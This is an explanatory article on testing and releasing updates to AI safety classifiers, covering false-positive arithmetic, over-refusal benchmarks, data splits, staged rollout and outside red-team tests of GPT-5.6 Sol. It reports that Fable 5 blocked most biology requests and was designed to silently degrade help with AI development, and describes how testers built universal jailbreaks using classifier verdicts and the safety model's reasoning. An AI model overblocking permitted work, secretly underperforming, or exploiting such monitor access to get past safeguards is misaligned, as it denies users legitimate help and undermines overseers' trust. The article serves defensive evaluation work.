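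Before a release, the maintainers mainly want to know whether the new version is worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided exact version of the test to check this. It also warns that treating two versions' results on the same items as independent exaggerates the uncertainty, which can hide a real decline. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many items as a standard formula for independent samples would require.

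Even with a result of 59%, the 30 new blocks may still include a real regression. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 requests are in Polish, and that the update newly blocks 12 of them and newly allows one. If the old version blocked two Polish requests, the new one blocks 13, or 6.5%. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would have a probability of about 0.3%.

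Maintainers who check many groups will find some uneven splits by chance. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares how language models handle advertising, corrects for this with the Holm procedure, which multiplies the smallest probability by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With ten language groups, the correction raises the Polish result to about 3%, which is still low enough to delay the release. Someone should also read all 30 newly blocked requests, which takes a few minutes and often reveals the cause faster than statistics.

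### The price of an extra catch

Small changes in the false positive rate matter because harmful requests are so rare. Imagine a service with 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are bypass attempts. An update raises recall from 60% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass attempts blocked | 60 | 95 |
| Bypass attempts missed | 40 | 5 |
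| Harmless requests blocked | about 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| Share of all blocks that are correct | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The update catches 35 more attempts and blocks about 20,000 more harmless requests, or about 570 for each extra attempt caught. This ratio depends heavily on the number of attempts. If there were 10,000 attempts a day instead of 100, it would be about six to one. Operators can only estimate the number of attempts, since they don't see the ones that every safeguard misses.

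If each wrong block wastes five minutes of a user's time, users lose about 48 hours for each extra bypass caught. That is far too much time to lose to block an invitation to a betting night, but very little to block detailed help with a biological weapon. Even if only one such weapon attempt in 100,000 would lead to an attack that killed a thousand people, each extra catch would save a hundredth of a life on average.

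This calculation can overstate the update's benefit. The 35 attempts may come from one determined person who soon finds another wording that works, and other safeguards might have stopped some of them anyway. An operator should count only the harm that the new version prevents.

Some wrong blocks also do more harm than others. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a biology request, the request now goes to Claude Opus 5, a weaker model. That may hardly matter for a question about a lab result. But it may remove a drug developer's reason for using Fable 5 at all, and drug developers will keep running into the problem every day.

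Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because, it said, misuse could be catastrophic. It argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. The argument is reasonable if the broad block is temporary and the only alternative is a later launch. It is weaker for a harm where a few extra days of training could make the classifier more precise.

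A severe harm doesn't always require stricter safeguards for everyone. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme that gives life science professionals access to several of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. Fewer of their requests are wrongly blocked, but they have to apply for access, and attackers would like to steal their accounts.

### Resetting the threshold

Before comparing versions, the maintainers should reset the new version's threshold. Otherwise they can't tell whether it has learned to recognise more bypasses or merely blocks more of everything.

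In the example above, suppose the new version would catch 85% of bypass attempts with its threshold set to keep false positives at the old 0.1%. Then 25 of the 35 extra catches would require no additional wrong blocks, and the other ten would account for all 20,000, or 2,000 each. An operator that would accept an average of 570 wrong blocks per extra catch might well not accept 2,000.

Sharma and colleagues searched for the best combination of thresholds for their input and output classifiers. They chose the pair that caught the most bypass attempts while staying within three limits on harmless requests:

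- An increase in refusals of at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several messages
- A refusal rate of at most 5% on single WildChat requests
- An increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, whose harmless requests look harmful

Separate limits prevent a good result on easy conversations from hiding a bad one on difficult requests. The limit on OR-Bench is loose because its difficult requests are unusual.

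If the maintainers aim for a false positive rate of 0.1% and set the threshold using 10,000 stored harmless requests, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be 0.05% or 0.18%. With 100,000 requests, the true rate would probably be between 0.08% and 0.12%. They should then measure the rate on different requests, because it will look slightly too low on the ones used to set the threshold.

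The refusal rate may still change on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues tuned their systems on WildChat, aiming for a refusal rate of 0.1%, and the systems refused less than that on Anthropic's production traffic. But another company's users might trigger more refusals than expected.

### How many trials a claim needs

A maintainer who blocks a reported bypass 20 times out of 20 has learned less than it seems. If the new version really blocked only 90% of attempts, it would still have a 12% chance of a perfect score. To claim with 95% confidence that it blocks more than 99%, the maintainers need enough successes that a 99% classifier would be unlikely to produce them all:

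0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

That means 299 independent trials without a failure:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| More than 90% blocked | 29 |
| More than 95% blocked | 59 |
| More than 99% blocked | 299 |
| More than 99.9% blocked | 2,995 |

With one failure, the 99% claim requires 473 trials instead of 299. The maintainers must choose the number of trials beforehand, because the stated confidence is wrong if they keep adding trials until the result looks good enough.

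Making the test prompts independent is harder than collecting 299 of them. Submitting one prompt 299 times tests only that prompt, and a deterministic classifier will return the same result every time. If one language model writes 299 variants, many may have similar phrasing. The claim then applies only to that model's variants, not to those a human attacker would write.

The same arithmetic applies to harmless requests. To show that a classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs to test 2,995 harmless requests with none wrongly blocked. A classifier with a true rate of 0.05% would usually fail that test, since it would block one or two on average. To show that such a classifier is below 0.1%, the operator needs tens of thousands of requests, which are easier to get from live traffic than from hand-labelled sets.

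### Public tests of excessive refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, with 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others concern violence in video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers also made small edits to the safe questions to produce 200 unsafe ones, which are meant to catch models that answer everything.

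Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to models reacting too strongly to particular words. When *ORFuzz* (2025) later tested five models, three refused none of the safe questions.

An easy test can't separate good classifiers from slightly better ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest for its classifier. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.00% for another classifier and presents this as an improvement. XSTest has 250 safe questions, so the first classifier wrongly blocked only two more of them than the second, 12 compared with 10.

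Harder test sets still show large differences. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classifier in front of Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of requests on OR-Bench-Hard. The model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the refusals. Maintainers who test a whole product should record which safeguard refused each request, or they may retrain the classifier to fix refusals that came from the main model.

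Counting refusals by searching for stock phrases is also unreliable. In the same experiments, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while checking the content of its answers gave 20.9%. The model often opened with a refusal and then answered the question.

The labels in these sets also need checking. *ORFuzz* found that human raters often disagreed with existing tests' labels for which requests were harmless. The labels may also conflict with an operator's policy. For example, a children's education service might deliberately block a question that is labeled safe in XSTest.

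More fundamentally, these tests don't represent what people ask. Every XSTest prompt is a single English question, with no earlier messages, files or code. A classifier that checks an answer token by token has more chances to wrongly stop a long answer than a short one, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores over neighbouring tokens. A test made of one-line questions therefore gives little evidence of how often a classifier would wrongly interrupt a two-hour coding session.

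Results on one test may not predict results on another. *SSP-Bench* compared models' scores on XSTest with their scores on newly generated boundary questions and found a weak negative correlation. It also found that models which refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones, so an update that makes a classifier stricter will probably increase refusals of harmless requests too.

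*PGuard* (2026) measured several versions of one classifier on public tests and real harmless traffic. Depending on the version, the classifier wrongly blocked an average of 6% to 15% of requests on XSTest and OR-Bench, but only 3.7% to 5.1% of real text requests and 0.1% to 0.6% of real requests that included other media, such as images. A maintainer who compared the versions by their public scores would expect a much larger difference than users would experience. Even a 3.7% rate would mean a very large number of wrong blocks for a large chatbot.

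Public tests are still useful for comparing an old version with a new one. If an update starts blocking "How can I kill a Python process?", the maintainers know at once that it has become too sensitive to the word "kill". But they should not quote the overall score as an estimate of how many users the classifier will block.

### Silent and staged release

To measure how an update would affect real users, the maintainers can run the new version beside the old one, a method called shadow deployment. Both versions score live traffic, but only the old one can block anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They measured the flag rate and found that the first-stage probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that takes more compute. The company needed this figure to estimate the running cost.

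Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the flag rate may be slightly higher than the false positive rate. The maintainers can read a sample of the requests on which the old and new versions disagree, since there are far fewer of these than there are requests overall. They can then add any that the new version wrongly blocked to the near-boundary test set.

In a silent trial, the new version can't check the main model's answer if the old version blocked the request before the model answered. The trial also can't show how people will react to being blocked or how attackers will adapt, and the reported bypass still works while the trial runs. A month was acceptable for a new system, but an urgent repair may allow only a day. On a service with 10 million requests a day, one day provides plenty of data on false positives.

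The maintainers can then release the new version to 1% of accounts, and to more if nothing goes wrong. They should assign versions by account, because if each request went to a random version, an attacker could resend a blocked request until the old version handled it.

In the 10-million-request example, a staged release to 1% of accounts would cover about 100,000 requests a day. If false positives rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, the maintainers would notice within hours, because there would be about 300 wrong blocks a day instead of 100. But these accounts would make only about one bypass attempt a day. A staged release is therefore a good test for wrong blocks, but the maintainers have to measure missed bypasses beforehand with stored attacks because the release is nearly useless for detecting them.

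Staging also leaves most accounts exposed to the reported bypass while it lasts. If the bypass is severe, the operator could instead run both versions on all traffic and block any request that either version would block. This closes the reported bypass without reopening an old one. However, it doubles the computation and wrongly blocks more requests (80 of the 10,000 harmless requests in the earlier comparison, instead of 50 or 55 with one version alone), so it makes sense only as a temporary measure.

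### Rollback

The maintainers should decide before releasing an update what would make them withdraw it, such as a false positive rate that stays above 0.2% for an hour. Otherwise a team that has worked on the update for weeks will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Sangfor's automated release rule is such a limit, but it applies only before deployment.

To return to the old version quickly, the maintainers need its weights, threshold, written policy and any stored examples saved together. If the classifier is a probe, they also need the matching version of the main model.

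Rolling back an update reopens the bypass that prompted it, so the maintainers should keep the temporary text rule available, even if it is switched off, until the new version has run for some time. If only one group of users has a problem, the maintainers can return just that group to the old version, unless the bypass is too dangerous to reopen.

### Reports of wrongful blocking

Users also report harmless requests that the classifier blocked. Maintainers should reproduce, grade and fix these errors as they do bypasses, and keep the cases permanently in a test set. In the earlier example, the update causes 20,000 additional wrong blocks a day. If 1% of the affected users complained, the maintainers would receive 200 reports a day, far more than they are likely to get about bypasses. Grouping the reports by subject is the only practical way to handle that many.

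People can report a block only if they know about it. Anthropic originally designed Fable 5 to limit its help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Users could not tell a deliberately worse answer from an ordinary bad one, so those affected by mistake would not have known to report the restriction.

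After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made these interventions visible. In an announcement quoted by Willison, the company said that developers using the model's API would also receive a reason for each refusal. Even a short reason helps a developer report the problem to the right team. Anthropic also told Fortune that users might see more false positives as it adapted the classifiers to new threats, as they did after it fixed the bypass that Amazon reported.

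Anthropic's biology update of August 2026 followed the same steps as a bypass repair, but to make the classifier less restrictive. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail and consulted internal and external experts. It then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

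This is a large improvement for people with everyday health questions, though it came about two months after the launch. Anthropic gave no figures for how many harmful requests each version misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the update lets more of them through. The classifier still blocks much professional work, including virology, toxicology and molecular design.

An update that fixes wrongful blocking can reopen a bypass, just as one that closes a bypass can block harmless requests. Maintainers should therefore test every fix for wrongful blocking against all previously closed bypasses. They should also be suspicious of complaints that all ask for the same narrow exception, since an attacker who can't get past a classifier may try to persuade its maintainers to loosen it.

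## Testing whether an update generalises beyond the reported bypasses

An update can block every reported bypass and pass all its regression tests but still miss the next rewording. Maintainers may overlook this failure if the classifier has overfitted to the reports, learning their particular texts instead of the technique behind them. Splitting the data differently exposes that problem. Maintainers may also overlook the failure if they tried version after version on the same test set until one scored well. They can detect this overfitting only with a new test set.

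### Splitting the data

Developers often set aside a random fifth of their examples for testing. When the examples are machine-written variants of a few bypasses, this badly inflates the score. Suppose developers have 20 reported bypasses and generate 200 variants of each. A random fifth of the 4,000 variants contains about 40 from each report, and the classifier has trained on the other 160. It can score well by recognising variants of those 20 bypasses, so the test doesn't measure whether it would recognise a new one.

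The maintainers should keep related examples together, either all in training or all in the test:

| What they hold out | What a good score suggests | What can still inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reports, with all their variants | The classifier handles reports it hasn't seen | Several reports may use the same technique |
| Whole techniques | It can block techniques that nobody has reported | One language model may have written all the variants |
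| Whole sources, such as a website, a customer or a generating model | It doesn't depend on one source's style | Sources copy from one another |
| Everything after a certain date | It would have coped with later attacks | Many later attacks repeat earlier ones |

Which reports the maintainers should hold out for testing depends on what they want to claim. To check whether an update fixed the classifier's weakness to one technique, they need reports of that technique that weren't used in the update. Holding out every report of the technique would test whether the classifier can block a technique it wasn't updated on, so a low score wouldn't mean that the fix had failed. The altered variants that Peng and colleagues used fall between these two kinds of test.

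The source of the examples matters because a classifier can learn to recognise who wrote a text. If a language model wrote all the bypasses and people wrote all the harmless requests, the classifier can separate them by style alone. It will then do well on any test built the same way but may do badly on bypasses written by people. Maintainers can have the same model write some of the harmless examples, and test on bypasses from another model or from live traffic, as Ming and colleagues did.

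Splitting training and test data by date comes closest to actual use, which is why Piet and colleagues put their bypass attempts in time order. If a model writes a variant in June from a report filed in March, the variant should be dated March. Otherwise, a split between those months would train the classifier on the report and test it on a near-copy. People also repost old bypasses, so it helps to score returning and new techniques separately.

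Keeping variants together makes it obvious how little evidence there is. If the maintainers hold out four of the 20 reports, they have 800 test prompts, but variants of one report tend to pass or fail together. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per report, and ρ measures how alike the results within a report are. It is 1 if the classifier always blocks all or none of a report's variants, and 0 if the result for one variant doesn't help predict the result for another. With ρ at 0.5, the 800 prompts give about as much information as eight independent ones. Generating another thousand variants of the same reports would barely change this, while adding four more reports would double it.

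With only 20 reports, maintainers can divide them into five groups of four, train five versions of the classifier that each leave out one group, test each version on the group it left out, and average the results. At Sangfor's six hours per version, the training would take 30 hours. The average is a rough estimate of how well the method handles new reports, so maintainers can then train the released version on all 20.

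### Trigger words in harmless text

A classifier can also overfit to individual words. If "ignore" is common in the training attacks and rare in the ordinary requests, blocking every text that contains it lowers the training error. But the classifier would then also block a request for help with an email that a client ignored. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it.

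*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this problem in classifiers that detect prompt injections. To build the test set, called NotInject, the researchers:

1. compared a collection of attacks with a collection of ordinary requests and listed the words that were much more frequent in the attacks;
2. removed words that had come up by accident; and
3. had language models write harmless, everyday sentences containing the remaining words.

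The set has 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. A classifier that relied on meaning would do about equally well on all three groups.

Some newer guardrails still don't. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran general safety classifiers on NotInject and counted these false positives:

| Guardrail | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 2 of 113 | 12 of 113 |
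| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 1 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 |

Granite's rise is too large to be chance, but the smaller ones could be. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own classifier, wrongly blocked none of the 339 sentences. This is a good result, but it would not be surprising from a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.5% of such sentences.

NotInject's words come from attacks known in 2024, so it may not detect a shortcut that a recent update created. Maintainers can follow the same steps with their own reports. For the hobby forum's betting filter, the word list might include "entry", "token" and "prediction", and the harmless sentences could be about arcade tokens and weather predictions. If the new version blocks more of these sentences than the old one, it has probably learned to associate the words themselves with betting. To check whether it also misses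 bypasses that lack these words, the maintainers can rewrite some held-out bypasses without them. A steep fall in recall would mean that the classifier relies on those words.

### Public and unseen prompts

Another weakness of published tests is that developers may have trained on the test prompts or close copies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

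The two groups of prompts differ in more than novelty. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through gets a respectable public score and a terrible score on the new prompts. The published rates allow an estimate for harmful prompts alone, if each guardrail did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general:

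| Guardrail | Public, all prompts | New, all prompts | Public, harmful only (estimate) | New, harmful only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard still shows a large drop after this correction, but LlamaGuard's 26-point drop almost disappears because it was already missing most of the public attacks. Young's claim that all the models got substantially worse on new prompts is therefore too strong, and the comparison also leaves out one of the ten guardrails. The prompt counts the paper lists for each source add up to 1,545 instead of the stated 1,445, but the percentages are consistent with the smaller number.

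It is less clear why the stronger guardrails did so badly. Young suggests they overfitted to public tests, perhaps because the tests' prompts were in their training data, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts, which Young wrote for the study, may also be harder, as many look like ordinary workplace or research questions. One published example is a question about what protects against social engineering, which many operators would want a chatbot to answer, so some apparent misses may be disagreements about policy. A fairer comparison would have new authors write prompts of the same types as the public ones, so that only the wording was unfamiliar.

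Maintainers should compare guardrails by their recall on unseen bypasses at the same false positive rate, and use the gap between performance on public and new prompts only as a warning that a public score is unreliable. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how small this gap is, but a guardrail that guessed at random would have no gap. Young's criterion would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which blocked about half of the harmful prompts in both groups and classified only 66% of harmless ones correctly. The newer Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B looks like the better choice because, although its gap is nearly six times as large, it blocked almost as many of the new harmful prompts and classified 88% of harmless ones correctly.

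ShieldGemma, like LLaDA-Guard, had no false positives on NotInject, but its two versions blocked only 32% and 45% of harmful prompts in Young's tests. It may have avoided false positives on trigger words partly because it flags relatively few prompts of any kind.

### Trying too many versions on one test set

A test set can mislead even if no test prompt ever enters the training data. Suppose the maintainers build 20 candidate updates, each of which would block 90% of all bypasses of a certain kind. They try all 20 on the same 200 bypasses and release the one with the best score. Luck alone spreads the scores out, with a standard deviation of

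√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 2.1 percentage points

When 20 equally good candidates are scored independently, the highest score is, on average, nearly 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring candidate will therefore appear to block about 94%, although it is no better than the other 19. If the release rule requires 93%, each candidate has about a 9% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 86%.

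Real candidates often share training data and make the same mistakes, so their scores vary less and the best score is less inflated. A larger test set also reduces the inflation. With 2,000 bypasses instead of 200, the best of the 20 would appear to block about 91%.

Reading the failures on a test set makes its later scores less trustworthy than using the set to choose between candidate classifiers does. A maintainer who looks at the 20 bypasses that got through and writes training examples to match them has turned the test into training data, even without copying any prompts. This is a sensible way to improve the classifier, but the next score on that set is no longer evidence about unseen bypasses.

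The simplest protection is for someone outside the team to keep a second, sealed set of bypasses and run only the final candidate on it. In the example, the winner would score 90% on this set on average. If the candidate fails and the team tries again, the second result is already slightly less trustworthy, so the keeper should count the attempts and publish that count with the score. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" to the team also limits what it learns about the set, since it can't use small differences in the score to decide what to change next.

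In 2015, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a way to consult a sealed set many times. The team submits a candidate and its score on an open set, and software compares that score with the candidate's score on the sealed set. If the two agree to within a threshold, to which the software adds a little random noise, it returns the open score. Otherwise, it returns the sealed score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the team needs a new sealed set.

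The method works because a team learns almost nothing about the sealed set as long as its results on the open set are sound. But the noise has to be large enough to hide individual prompts. With only a few hundred bypasses, that would take several percentage points of noise, enough to obscure the difference between two decent candidates. The method therefore suits large collections of harmless requests better than small collections of bypasses.

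For bypasses, regularly replacing the test set is more practical. The maintainers can test the deployed version on each month's new reports before adding them to the training data, so each report is first used to test a classifier that hasn't been trained on it. New reports may be easier or harder than old ones, though, so the maintainers should also run the previous version on the new set. If the previous version scored 80% on last month's reports and 60% on this month's, a new version that scores 75% on this month's is an improvement.

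### Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, the outside tester FAR.AI found no universal bypass of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while another outside tester, the AI Security Institute (AISI), found universal bypasses in every round of testing.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe FAR.AI's test, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The team broke known bypasses down into 67 components and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They sent these to each model as plain chat requests and kept the promising ones through three stages:

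| Stage | Harmful requests in each field | Share that an attack had to unblock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | 72, the full set | 75% |

The second stage uses fresh requests to guard against the selection effect described above, since an attack that succeeded by chance on eight requests is unlikely to keep succeeding on 24 more. Attacks that passed the third stage counted as universal. The random search found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the tester's choices added several hundred. Neither search found any for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

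Finding no bypass is good evidence against low-effort attacks built from this collection, but many attacks could still work. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, and zero successes in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true success rate of 0.3%, which would mean some 300,000 working combinations.

The automatic grader was also strict about what it counted as harmful, and in one check it missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged harmful. If it missed the same share of Sol's harmful answers, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would appear to work on 57% and fail the third stage. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to pass. The check didn't include Sol, so the grader's actual miss rate on Sol's answers is unknown.

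Most importantly, Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the model's answers. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but running them on so many attacks and requests would have cost too much.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI's testers could adjust their attacks because they could see the classifiers' verdicts in real time, the reasoning of the model that makes the final safety check, and the exact wording of that model's policy. Real attackers have none of this information. AISI often needed only hours to develop a universal bypass for cyber requests. Some of the bypasses worked through long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, and they appeared to leave its abilities intact. AISI's blog lists no post about these tests, so the public account is OpenAI's, though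 the company had little reason to exaggerate a failure of its own product.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A fixed list built from known techniques | Developed against this system over several rounds |
| Access | The ordinary interface for developers | Live verdicts, the safety model's reasoning and its policy |
| Tasks | Requests for information or code in five fields | Cyber requests, including long agent tasks |
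| Date | The week of 13 July, after the launch | Before the launch on 9 July |
| Universal bypasses | None found | Some in every round |

The results don't contradict each other. Before FAR.AI's test began, OpenAI had worked to fix the bypasses that AISI reported, and the two groups were looking for different things. The same pattern appeared with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal bypass, but AISI had developed one in six hours, according to The Decoder.

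OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal bypasses, then tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the bypass, almost the same as without it. With the safeguards on, the bypass succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after further repairs. This result shows only that the repairs stopped that one attack, and AISI expects further testing to find more bypasses like its own.

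A test of known techniques is therefore much more informative when a model fails than when it passes. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal bypass with its tools cost about $58 for Grok 4.5, and a developer whose model can be bypassed for so little clearly needs to improve it. For the two models that passed, FAR.AI put the cost above $14,000, if such a bypass exists at all. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that passing doesn't certify either model as secure.

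Maintainers can still use known techniques to test an update if they write new versions of them. Timm and colleagues expected verbatim public prompts to work poorly because developers block widely circulated texts, so they kept the method and rewrote the rest. They also covered several kinds of harm, which can reveal a fix that didn't extend to other fields. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal bypasses for biology among the tester's choices fell from ten to zero, but each of the other four fields had at least as many as before. A test of biology alone would have suggested complete success, though nobody outside the company knows whether a classifier update caused these changes.

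A public list of attacks is also a test set, and developers will now tune their safeguards to it. FAR.AI held some attacks back and plans to revise the list, which should help for the same reasons that it helps a company to seal and replace its internal test sets.

### Measuring generalisation in live use

After release, the reports themselves provide a test that nobody has tuned for. The maintainers can track the share of new reports that are variants of bypasses they had already closed:

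recurrence = reports of closed techniques ÷ all new reports

If a high share of reports are variants of earlier bypasses, the updates may have blocked particular texts and left the techniques working. But the share also depends on how many new techniques people report. If 10 of 40 reports are variants in one quarter and 8 of 20 in the next, the share rises from 25% to 40% even though there are fewer variants. The maintainers should give the number of variants and the total number of reports along with the share.

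Measured recurrence can also be lower than actual recurrence. A bounty that pays only for new techniques discourages people from reporting variants of old ones. Maintainers can also lower the figure by defining techniques so narrowly that every variant counts as new. To prevent this, someone should sort each report by technique before checking which update was supposed to catch it.

The time until the next bypass is easy to measure, but it can mislead because it also gets longer when people search less. Suppose testers used to find an average of one bypass per 100 hours of work. In the month after an update, they work only 50 hours and find none. If the update had no effect, the chance of finding none would still be about 61% (e^−0.5). They would need to work about 300 hours without finding a bypass for that chance to fall to 5%.

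Fewer people may look for bypasses after a bounty ends or a more interesting model is released elsewhere. Maintainers should therefore count hours of testing instead of days, though they can only guess how many hours the public spends. When they compare two periods, they should note any such events beside the figures. Offline monitoring gives a partial check, because malicious users keep trying to bypass the classifier after a bounty ends.

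The effort skilled testers need is a better measure of how hard the next bypass is to find, which is what maintainers want to know. The average should include the hours of testers who failed. Suppose ten testers get up to 20 hours each, and three find a bypass, after 5, 8 and 11 hours. Those three averaged 8 hours, but all ten together worked 164 hours, or about 55 hours per bypass.

The effort needed to find a bypass depends on the tester as well as the classifier. AISI's hours can't be compared with FAR.AI's dollars, because AISI had inside information and FAR.AI priced an attack that used its own software. Testers who return for a second round already know the system, so a new version may seem weaker than it is. Better tools have the same effect, and a bypass will cost less if the language models that write the attacks get cheaper, even with the same classifier.

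Maintainers can avoid most of these problems by testing the old and new versions at the same time. They divide the testers into two groups of similar skill, give everyone the same access and time limit, and have each group start with a different version without knowing which it is. If both groups need much longer to get past the new version, the update has probably made new bypasses harder to find, at least for people with similar skills and access.
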